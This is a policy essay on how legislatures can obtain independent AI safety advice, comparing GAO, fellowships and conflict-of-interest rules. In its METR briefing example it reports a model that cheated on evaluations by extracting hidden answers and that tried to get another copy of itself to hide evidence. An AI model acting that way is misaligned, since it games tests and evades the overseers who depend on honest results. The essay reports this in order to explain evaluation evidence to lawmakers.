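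NSCEB's draft addresses a different weakness, which is that Congress has never written technology assessment into GAO's legal duties. Congress has directed the work through reports attached to spending bills, so a new head of GAO could shrink the science team without breaking any law. The draft would require GAO to keep the team for ten years, after which Congress would have to renew it, and would guarantee its staff "complete research independence". It would also give the team its own line in GAO's budget request, which would help supporters protect the team but also make it easier for opponents to find.

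The draft authorises $13.4 million a year, which would pay for only 50 people at GAO's average cost, while GAO expected to employ 175. NSCEB doesn't specify whether this would be in addition to the team's existing funding. Congress would still have to vote for the money each year, because the text only authorises it, although NSCEB's summary describes the bill as appropriating it. The clause also refers to the wrong subsection for its end date, an error similar to the faulty reference in the companion Tech CONNECT draft.

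The draft would let GAO appoint temporary fellows for up to two years but would forbid them to disclose "commercially valuable information" to the public. That is reasonable for the design of a model, but a company could argue that the results of a failed safety test are also commercially valuable because publishing them would hurt sales. The draft should make clear that the restriction doesn't cover evidence of danger to the public.

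Neither proposal is close to becoming law. H.R. 10946 has had no known action since its introduction. In July, NSCEB was still looking for a sponsor in each chamber. Bills that haven't passed lapse when the Congress ends in early January, and their supporters have to start again. Four of the five sponsors of H.R. 10946 are Democrats, and their party will control both chambers in the next Congress, but Democrats did not revive OTA when they controlled both in 2021 and 2022.

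### GAO's budget

Congress's decision on GAO's funding may matter more than either bill. The House Appropriations Committee voted in May to cut GAO by 25%, or about $200 million. On 12 November, Senate Republicans instead proposed the $860 million GAO had requested, a rise of nearly 6%, according to Heller (2026) in *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*. Temporary funding runs out on 11 December. Appropriators hoped to finish some spending bills by then and leave the rest to the new Congress.

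GAO's science team could lose staff because of a dispute about spending law in which it plays no part. GAO has accused the Trump administration of breaking budget laws, and the White House's budget office replies that an agency of Congress has no authority over it. The House bill would also have stopped GAO's head from suing over withheld money without Congress's permission. GAO has had no permanent head since Gene Dodaro retired in 2025.

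Almost 200 employees left GAO after last year's funding fights, in which the agency avoided a proposed 40% cut. FedScoop's *GAO’s IT division has been ‘hard hit’ by departures* reports that even the full $860 million would support about 450 fewer positions than GAO had at the end of fiscal 2024. Orice Williams Brown, the acting head, told the House that staff losses might delay the start of new work. She said the information technology group had been hit particularly hard and that science and technology was among the priorities GAO would protect.

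A separate office would have avoided this fight, but like OTA in 1995, it would have had no larger agency to defend it. Congress is unlikely to abolish GAO, because it audits the whole government and members of both parties depend on it. A science team inside GAO is more likely to shrink gradually than to be closed, and gradual shrinkage attracts less attention.

### How embedded experts work

Fellowships place experts alongside the staff who write bills. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, told Transformer that congressional staff often come to him knowing only that their boss "wants to do something on AI". A fellow can turn that instruction into a list of possible bills, find out which ones other members have tried, and draft questions for a meeting with a company's lobbyist.

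TechCongress recruits people with technical backgrounds through applications and interviews. After a few weeks of orientation, the fellows interview with members' offices and committees, and are placed only if both sides agree. Placements usually last about a year. The Horizon Fellowship recruits specialists in AI, biotechnology and other emerging fields, trains them in how policy is made and helps them find placements of up to two years in Congress or a federal agency. Outside organisations usually fund the placements, so the host gets an extra staff member at little or no cost.

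Matching fellows with offices by mutual choice produces good working relationships but uneven coverage. Offices that already care about AI will compete for a fellow, while those that don't see the need may never apply. The members who know least about AI safety are therefore the least likely to have someone to explain it. This is less of a problem for an assessment office because everyone can read its reports, though those same members may not.

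States have similar schemes. The California Council on Science and Technology, a non-profit, trains scientists and engineers with doctorates for about a month, then places them in the state legislature for a year. They analyse bills, write briefings and help to prepare hearings. Demand for such help is large, as few state legislatures have an assessment office and, by Transformer's count, legislators in 48 states had introduced 1,346 AI bills in 2026 by the summer.

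The Foundation for American Innovation's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship teaches people who already work in Congress or the administration. Hammond sees a shortage of technical talent throughout Congress, "especially on the right". The benefits of training existing staff should last longer than those of lending them a scientist, because many of the staff will still be there after the course. But a short course can't teach a lawyer to notice that a safety test had too few trials.

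Some members are building a substitute from their own contacts. In November, a cross-party group in the House launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen members. Lau and colleagues report that when an AI system fails or an attacker compromises it, the caucus plans to call its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies, then tell Congress what happened. This could be very fast, but Congress's first account of an accident might come from the company responsible, with no permanent staff to check it.

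### What offices and fellows each do better

Suppose news of another attack like the one on Hugging Face broke on a Monday morning. A fellow could brief the member by lunchtime, relying mostly on the company's statement and a few calls to former colleagues. GAO's specialists could advise a committee by Tuesday, after comparing the company's account with earlier incidents. A Spotlight might follow in three months. A full assessment of how to contain AI agents would take at least a year, but it could cover insurance, criminal law and testing standards, which the first briefings would not have had time to address.

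The fellow's advice would also be the hardest to check, because it would reach one member or one party's staff, usually in private, and a mistake might go unnoticed until it appeared in a bill. An office's report goes through review and reaches both parties. Legislators therefore have good reason to use a fellow for the first questions and an office for the claims a law depends on.

Fellows look much cheaper mainly because there are few of them and someone else pays. At GAO's average cost per position, the $100 million that Graves estimates for a new OTA would pay for about 370 specialists, well short of one for each of the 535 members. A smaller number could work for committees, as NAPA proposed, and cover most AI bills. They would still need somewhere to send questions that take longer than a week to answer.

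Fellowships are weakest at providing continuity. A fellow who joins an office for 2026 leaves just as the new Congress arrives, with new committee chairs and dozens of new members. If Congress passed a law requiring companies to report AI incidents, someone would have to compare the fifth year's reports with the first year's. By then, four or five groups of fellows would have come and gone, and each new group would have had to learn from the files what the last one knew.

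## Independence from parties, governments and companies

An adviser is independent to the extent that parties, the executive, companies and funders can't control the adviser's findings. Few advisers could be independent in every respect. A fellow paid by an outside organisation isn't, and neither is a GAO analyst whose budget Congress can cut.

### Six kinds of control

An adviser's independence from parties, governments and companies depends on who appoints them, who can dismiss them, who sets the budget, who chooses the questions, who can stop publication, and who controls access to the evidence. A bad rule on any of these undermines that independence, even if the other rules are good.

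Leaders don't need to interfere with an adviser if they appoint one who already agrees with them. The written rule for appointments may also not show who really makes the choice. For example, the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate appoint the director of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates what bills would cost. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Budget Office*, they have in practice followed the recommendations of the two budget committees, but this is only a custom.

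The power to dismiss advisers influences them mainly through fear. An adviser who could lose the job over one sentence may soften it, and nobody outside the office will see the first draft. Cutting the office's budget is a cruder way to apply pressure. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had a board divided evenly between the parties, but it still closed when Congress stopped funding it.

Even an adviser whom nobody can sack or censor is easy to ignore if nobody asks about an awkward subject. The law governing the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), in *§ 601. Establishment* and the following section of the U.S. Code, makes serving the budget committees the office's main duty. Individual members can get information that CBO has already compiled for those committees, but anything more only "to the extent available". Under a similar rule, an AI safety adviser would mostly answer questions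 from the committee in charge of an AI bill, and a member who doubted the bill would get less help.

Whoever controls publication decides when a finding comes out and who presents it first. The White House budget office coordinates much of what federal agencies report to Congress, which gives the President a say in what members hear. Congress has written some laws to keep the President out of that process.

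Access to evidence is the part of independence that matters most for AI safety. When Congress considers a tax bill, the Congressional Budget Office must use the Joint Committee on Taxation's revenue estimates rather than its own. This probably does little harm, because the joint committee also works for Congress. But an AI safety adviser who could read only system cards would similarly depend on the companies that a proposed law would regulate.

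Maximising all six protections would be a mistake. An adviser with a job for life, a guaranteed budget and a free choice of subjects would have little reason to answer a committee's question before a vote, and might spend the year on a problem that no bill addresses, so members would soon stop asking. A sensible arrangement is to let legislators set the deadlines and choose most of the questions, and let the adviser control the answers. The adviser should also have some time, perhaps a fifth, for subjects that no member wants to raise.

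### An adviser whom one chamber can dismiss

Under NSCEB's Tech CONNECT draft, either chamber could remove the adviser by a simple vote, which could weaken the adviser's independence. However, CBO's director has worked under the same rule since Congress created the office in 1974, and neither chamber appears to have used the power, even though CBO regularly tells members that their bills cost more than they had hoped.

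The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) is probably safe from political retaliation because Congress needs its cost estimates to run the budget process, and because a party that sacked a director over one estimate could expect the other party to do the same later. No congressional procedure requires an AI safety assessment, so CBO's record is encouraging but weak evidence that a new adviser would be as safe.

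Requiring both chambers to agree on a dismissal would protect an adviser when each party controls one chamber, but it would make no difference in the Congress elected in November 2026. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will have at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 from January, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Requiring a two-thirds vote in both chambers would protect an adviser in that Congress, because some Republicans would have to agree. Such a vote takes 290 members in a full House and 67 in a full Senate. Allowing removal only for misconduct or incapacity would also help.

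Leaders can also get rid of an adviser without a vote by waiting for the term to end. A CBO director serves four years and can be reappointed without limit, so a director who wants another term has a reason to please the people who decide on reappointment. The five-year renewable term in NSCEB's draft has the same weakness. A single long term, like the seven years proposed in Canada, removes that incentive but also forces out a good adviser when the term ends.

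If one chamber alone can dismiss the adviser, the adviser can still give honest advice but depends on the majority's restraint to keep the job. That is weak protection for a new post with few established users.

### Unpublished tests under a confidentiality agreement

A company might offer to show the adviser its unpublished safety tests if the adviser signed a confidentiality agreement. Seeing the tests could greatly improve the advice. For example, the adviser might discover that the company had left a failed test out of its system card. But if the agreement prohibited any mention of that test, the adviser couldn't tell the committee about it, and members could easily take the adviser's silence to mean that there was no problem.

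The law governing CBO is the nearest model, although it covers government departments, not companies. Until Congress changed it in September 2024, a department could withhold material if disclosing it would break the law. According to the U.S. Code, departments must now give CBO's director any available material the director considers necessary, and the director must keep it as confidential as the law requires the department to. The duty applies "with or without written agreement", so a department can't delay by arguing over terms.

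NSCEB's draft would let an agency refuse the adviser's request whenever the law prohibits disclosure. Congress had removed a similar exception for CBO almost two years before NSCEB published the draft. Copying the newer CBO wording would be a simple improvement, and it might let the adviser see results that a company gave to a government tester in confidence.

A company that shares its results voluntarily can set its own terms, and can stop sharing after a critical report. The adviser should therefore insist on the right to tell the committee whether the unpublished results support the company's public claims, and what the company refused to show. The company could have a few days to check a draft for trade secrets and security details, but no say over the conclusions. The adviser would also need permission to warn the committee about a serious danger, and committee members should be able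 to read the adviser's agreement with the company.

GAO's covert tests of four AI systems show that an office can publish its conclusions while withholding the sensitive details. But GAO didn't need a company's permission to describe the results, because it had produced them itself.

An adviser who can't get these terms should turn down the tests and tell the committee why. The advice would rest on less evidence, but members would at least know that.

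### An accurate finding that helps one party

Suppose one party supports a bill requiring companies to get outside testing before they release a model, and the other party opposes it. The adviser correctly finds that a company's own tests don't support its claim that its model is safe. By that afternoon, the bill's supporters are quoting the finding in interviews.

An adviser whose finding helps one party is still independent if nobody controlled the finding. Almost any finding relevant to a bill will help one side, so an adviser who never helped anyone would be useless. An independent adviser would have published the same words in the same week if they had helped the other party. Outsiders can't observe this directly, but the adviser can make it easier to check by agreeing on the question and the publication date with both parties before anyone knows the answer.

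Trying too hard to look balanced can bias an adviser. An adviser who has annoyed one party twice may look for a finding that will please it, or hedge the next unwelcome result too heavily. Counting how many findings helped each party wouldn't detect this, because the evidence on a bill may favour one side.

Independence is much harder to maintain when a finding helps the minority and the majority can dismiss the adviser. The adviser may then lose the job despite being accurate and fair.

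### Conflicts from pay and careers

Even if no party, government or company controls an adviser, the adviser can still have a conflict of interest. This means that other duties, income or prospects could sway the advice, whether or not they do.

Staff on loan from industry bring expertise but may not be independent of their employers. Transformer reports that the UK's science department has fellowships that encourage people in industry to spend a year in the public sector. These fellows advise the executive, but H.R. 10946, the House bill to revive OTA, would let Congress bring in engineers from companies on similar terms. The engineers would know how companies actually test their models, but many would expect to return to their employers. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, makes a related point that Nvidia has many chip experts but also has money at stake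 in the rules on chip sales.

Borrowing staff from government agencies, not just companies, could weaken an adviser's independence. A draft from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) would let executive agencies lend staff to the adviser. An official on loan from the department that tests AI models might have to assess those tests and then return to work for the people who ran them.

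The draft also allows unpaid volunteers, who would need income from another source. Members of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, an executive body, are also unpaid, but they come from outside government, so readers expect them to have other employers. Readers might not expect this of a volunteer in the adviser's office, who would be writing in the name of Congress.

Conflicts of interest from shareholdings are easier to measure. An adviser with $400,000 of shares in an AI company would lose $20,000 if a strict law reduced the company's value by 5%. Many qualified candidates will have shares from earlier jobs at AI companies, including some who left because they were worried about safety. Those who left may be their former company's best-informed critics while still profiting from its success.

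The prospect of a later job is the hardest conflict of interest to deal with because it leaves no record. A 30-year-old adviser will need several more jobs, and AI companies offer some of the best-paid ones. Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026) reports that TechCongress has placed 140 technology experts in congressional offices and that, according to its founder, Travis Moore, two-thirds of its graduates have moved into public service or non-profits. Some of the remaining third or so presumably went to technology companies.

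Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* makes the stronger claim that everyone who completed the Horizon Fellowship stayed in policy or public service. Founders Pledge recommends charities to donors and was arguing for giving Horizon more money. A job in policy can also be on a company's policy team.

### The dispute over Horizon's fellows

In October 2023, Politico reported that the foundation Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. The three senators leading the work on AI legislation for Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, each had one of these fellows. Another fellow had gone directly from OpenAI to Senator Richard Blumenthal's office. Critics feared that the fellows were part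 of a network that would draw Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict companies sooner.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service ran the fellowship at the centre of the dispute. Its executive director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied in November 2023 in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* He acknowledged that Open Philanthropy had set up the programme and provided almost $3 million for the 2022 fellows, but said he had run it independently. Horizon took no policy positions, he said, and refused money from donors who wanted to influence particular policies. Fellows and their hosts decided what the fellows worked on.

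Zwetsloot, who had been a contractor at OpenAI for a few months, also denied that former employees of AI companies necessarily support those companies. He said some are quite critical because of what they saw there. That is plausible, as the former employees who testified to British MPs in October 2026 had left over safety concerns.

His reply addresses the charge that the funder gave fellows instructions, and Lazzaro's summary contains no example of one. But the reply doesn't address the funder's choice of which specialists to support. A foundation worried about AI catastrophes doesn't have to tell anyone what to think, because it can pay for more specialists in the subject. A senator with an AI specialist in the office will hear more about AI risks than one with a labour economist, even if both experts are fair. Open Philanthropy's position was also complicated because it had committed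 $30 million to OpenAI in 2017.

The dispute later moved to exports of advanced computer chips. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* links Horizon's funders and founders to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members fear that badly managed AI could be catastrophic, and many support limits on advanced chip sales to China. Horizon's own profiles describe two fellows who worked on such limits, one for a House committee and one at the federal bureau in charge of export controls.

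Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, also hosted a fellow. In August 2025 he introduced a bill that would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office didn't reply when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest and accused the AI industry of placing its staff in Congress. His first charge is stronger than his second. Banks's office had also worked with Senator Elizabeth Warren's on letters raising concerns about Nvidia's links with China, and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, would be unlikely to fund such work. The more serious problem is that fellows worked on policies that mattered to the movement behind much of their funding, which is a conflict of interest even if no fellow changed any bill.

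Horizon told the Examiner that its fellows and donors span the political spectrum and that the hosts direct all the fellows' work. The Examiner counted nine fellows who had gone to Republican congressional offices and six who had gone to Democratic ones. Some fellows have published essays criticising the predictions of catastrophe. This is good evidence against party bias and some evidence against a shared ideology. It is weaker evidence against bias in the choice of subject, because both parties got their specialists from the same programme.

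Zwetsloot said in 2023 that Horizon would have to raise money from a wider range of sources. That year it received $11.8 million from Good Ventures. The Examiner says the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife run both Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy. In 2024 the two largest grants in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a listing based on tax filings, were $7.5 million from National Philanthropic Trust, with the stated purpose "HEALTH", and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both organizations manage funds for other donors, who recommend where the money should go, so the filings don't show whose money it was.

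Horizon says it accepts no corporate or government money, according to fundsforNGOs. But Moskovitz made his fortune at the company that is now Meta, which builds AI models, so this policy doesn't exclude money made in the industry.

The programme has continued. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) advertised places for 2027 in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, and described a community of more than 100 fellows and alumni.

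### Privately paid staff at the White House

The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the President, has depended heavily on borrowed staff. It is an executive body, so the case applies to a legislature only by analogy. Blevins (2023), in *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*, reports that fellows and staff on loan made up more than half of the office under George W. Bush and in Donald Trump's first term, and about two-thirds under Bill Clinton and Barack Obama. Some came from other federal agencies. Others came from universities and non-profits under a 1970 law that allows such loans, and outside money could pay their salaries.

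Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, reportedly helped fund the salaries of more than two dozen Biden administration officials through the Federation of American Scientists. The money indirectly paid two people while they were at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, including, for six weeks, its chief of staff. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, argued that they could have shaped policy in areas where Schmidt had a financial interest.

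None of this proves that Schmidt's money changed a decision, and six weeks is a short time. But outsiders had little chance of finding out whether it had. In January 2023 Senator Chuck Grassley gave OSTP until the 24th to hand over its records of staff on loan, but his office had received nothing by 6 February. GAO had reviewed the loan programme across the government a year earlier and found it useful for filling gaps in technical skills, though it thought agencies might need better data and closer oversight.

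OSTP borrows staff because the budget Congress gives it, $7.96 million for fiscal 2023, doesn't pay for enough of them. Without a budget of its own, the adviser's office in NSCEB's draft could easily end up borrowing staff too.

### Hiring experts instead of borrowing them

Kevin Kosar, a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute think tank, told Transformer that privately funded fellowships are broadly good, especially when they persuade technical people to stay in government. But he also thinks they expose a weakness, and asks why Congress relies on the private sector for expertise when it "can just hire it itself".

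The people who run the fellowships largely agree with him. Moore told Roll Call that Congress's expertise "needs to live in-house", and Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellowships alone aren't a long-term solution. Replacing the fellows with permanent staff would not be expensive. Even if all 15 congressional fellows in the Examiner's count had served at the same time, 15 permanent specialists at GAO's average cost of $268,000 would cost about $4 million a year. Kosar's explanation is that few members will argue for more staff because voters often assume Congress already has too many.

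Hiring permanent specialists would end the dependence on private donors, but a specialist can still own shares in an AI company or hope to work for one. Congress would need other rules for those conflicts of interest.

### What the remedies cost in recruitment

There is little hard evidence on how such rules affect recruitment for AI posts, so the last column of the table is a judgement based on who the likely candidates are.

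| Remedy | What it deals with | What it leaves | Likely cost in recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Hidden ties, by letting readers judge them | The ties themselves | Low, mainly a loss of privacy |
| Recusal (stepping aside from a question) | A tie to a particular company | Sympathy for the industry in general | Low for the candidate, but the office needs a substitute |
| Divestment (selling shares) | Shareholdings | Friendships and later jobs | High for people leaving AI companies, low for most academics |
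| Waiting period before joining an AI company | A quick move to a company the adviser has assessed | Moves after the period ends | High for younger specialists, low for people near retirement |
| Public salary | Dependence on an outside payer | Shares and later jobs | High if Congress pays far less than industry |

Every adviser and fellow should have to disclose who funds them, because doing so is a small burden. To be effective, the declaration must name the original donor, not only the last organisation to handle the money. Some donors would stop giving as a result, and the programmes would have fewer places to offer.

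Recusal works better in a large office, where a colleague can take over the question, than for a lone adviser. A lone adviser who had recently left OpenAI would have had to recuse themselves from advising on the Hugging Face attack, the incident that legislators most needed someone to explain.

Divestment is the clearest remedy for shareholdings but can be the most expensive for the candidate. Shares in a private company may be hard to sell, and an employee who leaves early may lose shares that the company has promised but not yet handed over. A legislature could allow advisers a year to sell, provided they recuse themselves until they have sold.

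The current American law on former officials, which NSCEB would extend to the adviser's office, restricts lobbying, but an adviser could still leave and immediately start designing tests for an AI company. A waiting period would delay such moves. A two-year ban would seriously deter candidates, since a specialist's knowledge of AI models goes out of date much sooner than that. Six months on full pay would be easier to accept. It would cost about $52,500 a person at $105,000 a year, the base salary of most Horizon fellows in 2023.

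Horizon deliberately keeps its pay moderate. Zwetsloot said higher salaries could attract people who would never work for government pay afterwards. The UK Government instead exempted AISI, an executive body, from the usual civil service pay limits to attract top talent. Moderate pay should attract people who are likely to stay in public service, which also reduces conflicts of interest over later jobs, but higher pay is more likely to attract people who have recently tested the newest models.

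It seems worth losing some candidates to ensure that permanent advisers draw a public salary, sell any AI shares and observe a short paid waiting period before moving to industry. One-year fellows need lighter rules, mainly full disclosure and recusal, because an engineer who had to sell her shares for a one-year placement and then wait six months before returning to industry would probably not apply.

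## Explaining disputed AI safety evidence to lawmakers

An adviser with a secure job and no shares in AI companies still has to work out what new, often unreviewed evidence means, and explain it to lawmakers when experts interpret the same result differently.

The adviser should give the date and the name of the model with every finding. If no journal has reviewed a study, the adviser has to do part of the reviewers' job, such as checking whether the researchers chose their main measure before they saw the results. If a company took part, the adviser should ask what it paid for, which data it supplied and whether it could have stopped publication. When experts disagree, the adviser needs to know whether they dispute the data, the interpretation or the policy, because members can settle only disputes over policy by voting.

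### Pielke's four roles

*SERIES*, Pielke's online introduction to his book *The Honest Broker*, describes four roles that scientists can take in politics. The table applies them to an invented case, a committee considering a bill to require outside testing of AI models before release.

| Role | What the expert does | What the committee would hear |
|---|---|---|
| Pure scientist | Publishes research and stays out of the decision | A summary of research on testing AI models |
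| Science arbiter | Answers factual questions that members ask | How often outside testers have got past companies' safeguards, if a member asks |
| Issue advocate | Argues for one option or a few | Reasons to pass the bill |
| Honest broker | Sets out the options and their likely consequences | What would probably follow from passing the bill, testing only the largest models, making companies publish their own tests, or doing nothing |

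Pielke doubts that pure scientists exist in practice. In the book's last chapter, *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Pielke (2007) calls the role of open advocates noble. He objects to a fifth type, the stealth issue advocate, who presses for a policy while claiming only to report the science. An adviser who wanted the testing bill to pass could do this without making a false statement, by mentioning only the tests that models had failed.

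An adviser's role should depend partly on the question. Pielke contrasts a tornado with abortion. People in a tornado's path all want to survive, so they mainly need to know where it's heading, but research won't make opponents agree about abortion. AI safety involves both kinds of question. Nearly every member would want to know whether a model could help someone attack a hospital's computers, but members disagree about how long a company should have to delay a useful product to reduce that risk. A legislative science adviser should therefore act as a science arbiter on the first question and an honest broker on the second. Open advocacy is a respectable job, but an adviser who took it up would lose the trust of members on the other side.

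### Why the choice of options is never neutral

An honest broker can't present every possible option. *Roles for scientists in policymaking* (Roussos, 2023) argues that scientists therefore have to decide which ones are feasible or attractive, and that these decisions involve values. Roussos's example comes from SAGE, the committee that advised the UK Government on COVID-19. In February and March 2020, its scientists described restrictions on travel and movement as "draconian", which helped keep those options out of the early discussions. *COVID-19 and the Paradox of Scientific Advice* (2021) reports that members of SAGE later said in interviews that they hadn't seriously considered a lockdown, partly because they thought it would be politically unacceptable.

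Values also affect how scientists gather and report evidence. Jasanoff (2008) makes this point about gathering it in *Speaking Honestly to Power*, her review of Pielke's book for American Scientist, and Steele makes it about reporting in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*. Jasanoff adds that offering more options isn't always helpful. In 1984 the Warnock report on embryo research helped calm a bitter British argument by proposing a single limit of 14 days, after which experiments had to stop. She would rather experts acted as honest brokers of scientific alternatives, open about the limits of what they know.

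The philosopher Heather Douglas accepts that values influence scientists' judgments and wants scientists to use them responsibly. If a pollutant might be causing deaths but the proof is incomplete, she thinks advisers should stress the danger, because missing a real danger would be worse than raising a false alarm. *The Myth of Objective Scientists*, a reply to her in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that scientists should just explain what the science does and doesn't prove. That rule is better for an adviser who serves rival parties, but it still requires value judgments, because an adviser with one page has to leave something out and there is no neutral way to choose what.

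The objection is correct, but the adviser can still limit the harm. SAGE's scientists were guessing what the public would tolerate. Knowing this is part of a legislator's job, so a legislature's adviser never needs to drop an option on political grounds. The adviser could ask each party which options it wants assessed, add any that the parties have missed, and state in a sentence what the briefing leaves out and why.

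### A briefing on how long a task AI can complete

In June 2026, the non-profit research group METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and tried to estimate the length of software task it can complete half the time. Length means the time a person would need, so a result of 11 hours doesn't mean that the model ran for 11 hours, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains. METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

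The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the result in three ways, each treating the cheating attempts differently.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% confidence interval | What the estimate takes for granted |
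|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model couldn't have done those tasks honestly |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The remaining tasks are enough to judge by |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Finding the answer is as good as doing the work |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. The interval around the middle estimate runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work. It is this wide because excluding attempts that involved cheating left no data on several informative long tasks. METR doesn't regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which it trusts its tasks.

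Supporters and opponents of strict rules could both mislead the committee with figures from METR, an independent tester. A supporter could say that AI can now do nearly seven weeks of expert work by itself. An opponent could reply that METR put OpenAI's new model at only 11 hours, about the same as a rival's earlier model.

A fair summary might read: "METR could not reliably measure how long a task this model can complete. The model cheated unusually often, and METR's estimates run from 11 to over 270 hours depending on how it scores the cheating. METR judges from other evidence, some supplied by OpenAI, that the model is not far ahead of the best existing ones."

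The adviser should be ready to explain which figure bears on which worry. A lawmaker who asks whether the model could replace programmers needs to know what it can do without cheating, so the lowest figure is the most relevant, though it may be too low. A lawmaker worried about another attack like the one on Hugging Face should pay more attention to the cheating than to the hours, because a model that finds and exploits bugs in a test may do the same elsewhere.

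Members should also hear how much control OpenAI had over what METR published. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that drew on private information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A legislature's own adviser should insist on terms that give it more independence.

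Experts could also reasonably dispute one of the evaluation's judgements. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which the model misbehaved, including attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported these incidents, reasoning that the company would probably notice worse behaviour too. METR added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

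The reasoning is sound, but some members will find it exasperating because any result now seems to be bad news. A low cheating rate in a newer model wouldn't settle much by itself. According to METR, finding out whether a model had really improved would take deep access to the company's internal systems, which an ordinary test before release doesn't provide. The June figures also can't show how long a task any later model can complete. Before using them, the adviser should look for a newer test and tell the committee if there isn't one.

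### A briefing on whether AI helps novices in a laboratory

METR tested a model working alone, while *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help people. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to the leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked separately on tasks chosen to model biological work that someone could misuse. The researchers registered their main measure in advance, and the people who judged the results didn't know which group had produced them.

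That main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) did so, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a gap that small. Two more successes in the first group would have put it ahead.

The trial's main weakness is that so few participants finished. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and the specialists and forecasters it surveyed had also been too optimistic. With so few finishing, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so a result of "no significant difference" is much weaker evidence of no effect than it sounds.

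The researchers then used a statistical model to combine the results from all five of the trial's tasks. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so access could also reduce the success rate by about a quarter. They put the probability of at least some benefit at 85.5%. They did this analysis after the trial, having seen how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one, although other versions of the model gave broadly similar answers.

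The team estimated a ratio of 1.32 for the whole sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Members may get almost 2.9 instead if they multiply three 1.42s together, one for each core task. The team's estimate is easier to grasp as counts of people. If 66 in every 1,000 novices would finish with the internet alone, about 87 would finish with the models' help, though the number could be as low as 46 or as high as 155.

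An opponent of regulation could say that a controlled trial found that AI did not help novices with dangerous biology, but they would be treating a weak test as proof of no effect. A campaigner could say that AI makes novices 40% more likely to succeed, but they would be leaving out the interval around that estimate and the fact that the estimate came later.

A fair version might read: "In a mid-2025 trial, very few novices completed the core tasks, with or without AI. The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. A later analysis suggests that AI helped modestly, but its effect could range from slightly reducing novices' success to more than doubling it. The trial did not test the models available today."

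Other evidence also suggested that the language models helped modestly. For 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked, the completion rate was higher among people with the models than among those without. Over the weeks, people with the models came to think them less useful, while people without them grew more convinced that the models would have helped. A committee that called a few participants as witnesses could have come away with either impression.

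Two funders, the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. The Forum is an industry body set up by AI companies. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design, but this is only partly reassuring, and the adviser should mention the connection. One of the senior researchers also works at METR, and findings from such a small field are not always as independent as they look.

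Newer models might help novices more, and people are getting better at using them. The trial can't show how much either change matters, or how much the models would help someone with real training. The researchers warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. However, the models ran without the safety classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests, so the participants may have had more help than an ordinary customer would get.

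### How to report disagreement

In both briefings, a member could easily mistake a value judgment for a finding. In 2020, for example, a committee advising the US Government on vaccines proposed vaccinating essential workers before older people. Its members accepted that more people would die as a result, but called the difference "minimal". *COVID-19 and the Paradox of Scientific Advice* reports that critics pointed to thousands of extra deaths, and the committee moved people over 75 up the list. The number of deaths was a matter of evidence, but whether it was minimal was for the public and its representatives to decide. They could do so only because the committee had published its data and reasoning.

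A rough calculation can help separate the two. Suppose a bill would cost AI companies £20 million a year and halve the chance of an accident costing £10 billion. The bill would pay for itself on average if that chance was above 0.4% a year. The adviser should explain what can be inferred about the chance from the evidence, and in this case would have to admit that neither METR's tests nor the laboratory trial could distinguish a chance of 0.1% from one of 1%.

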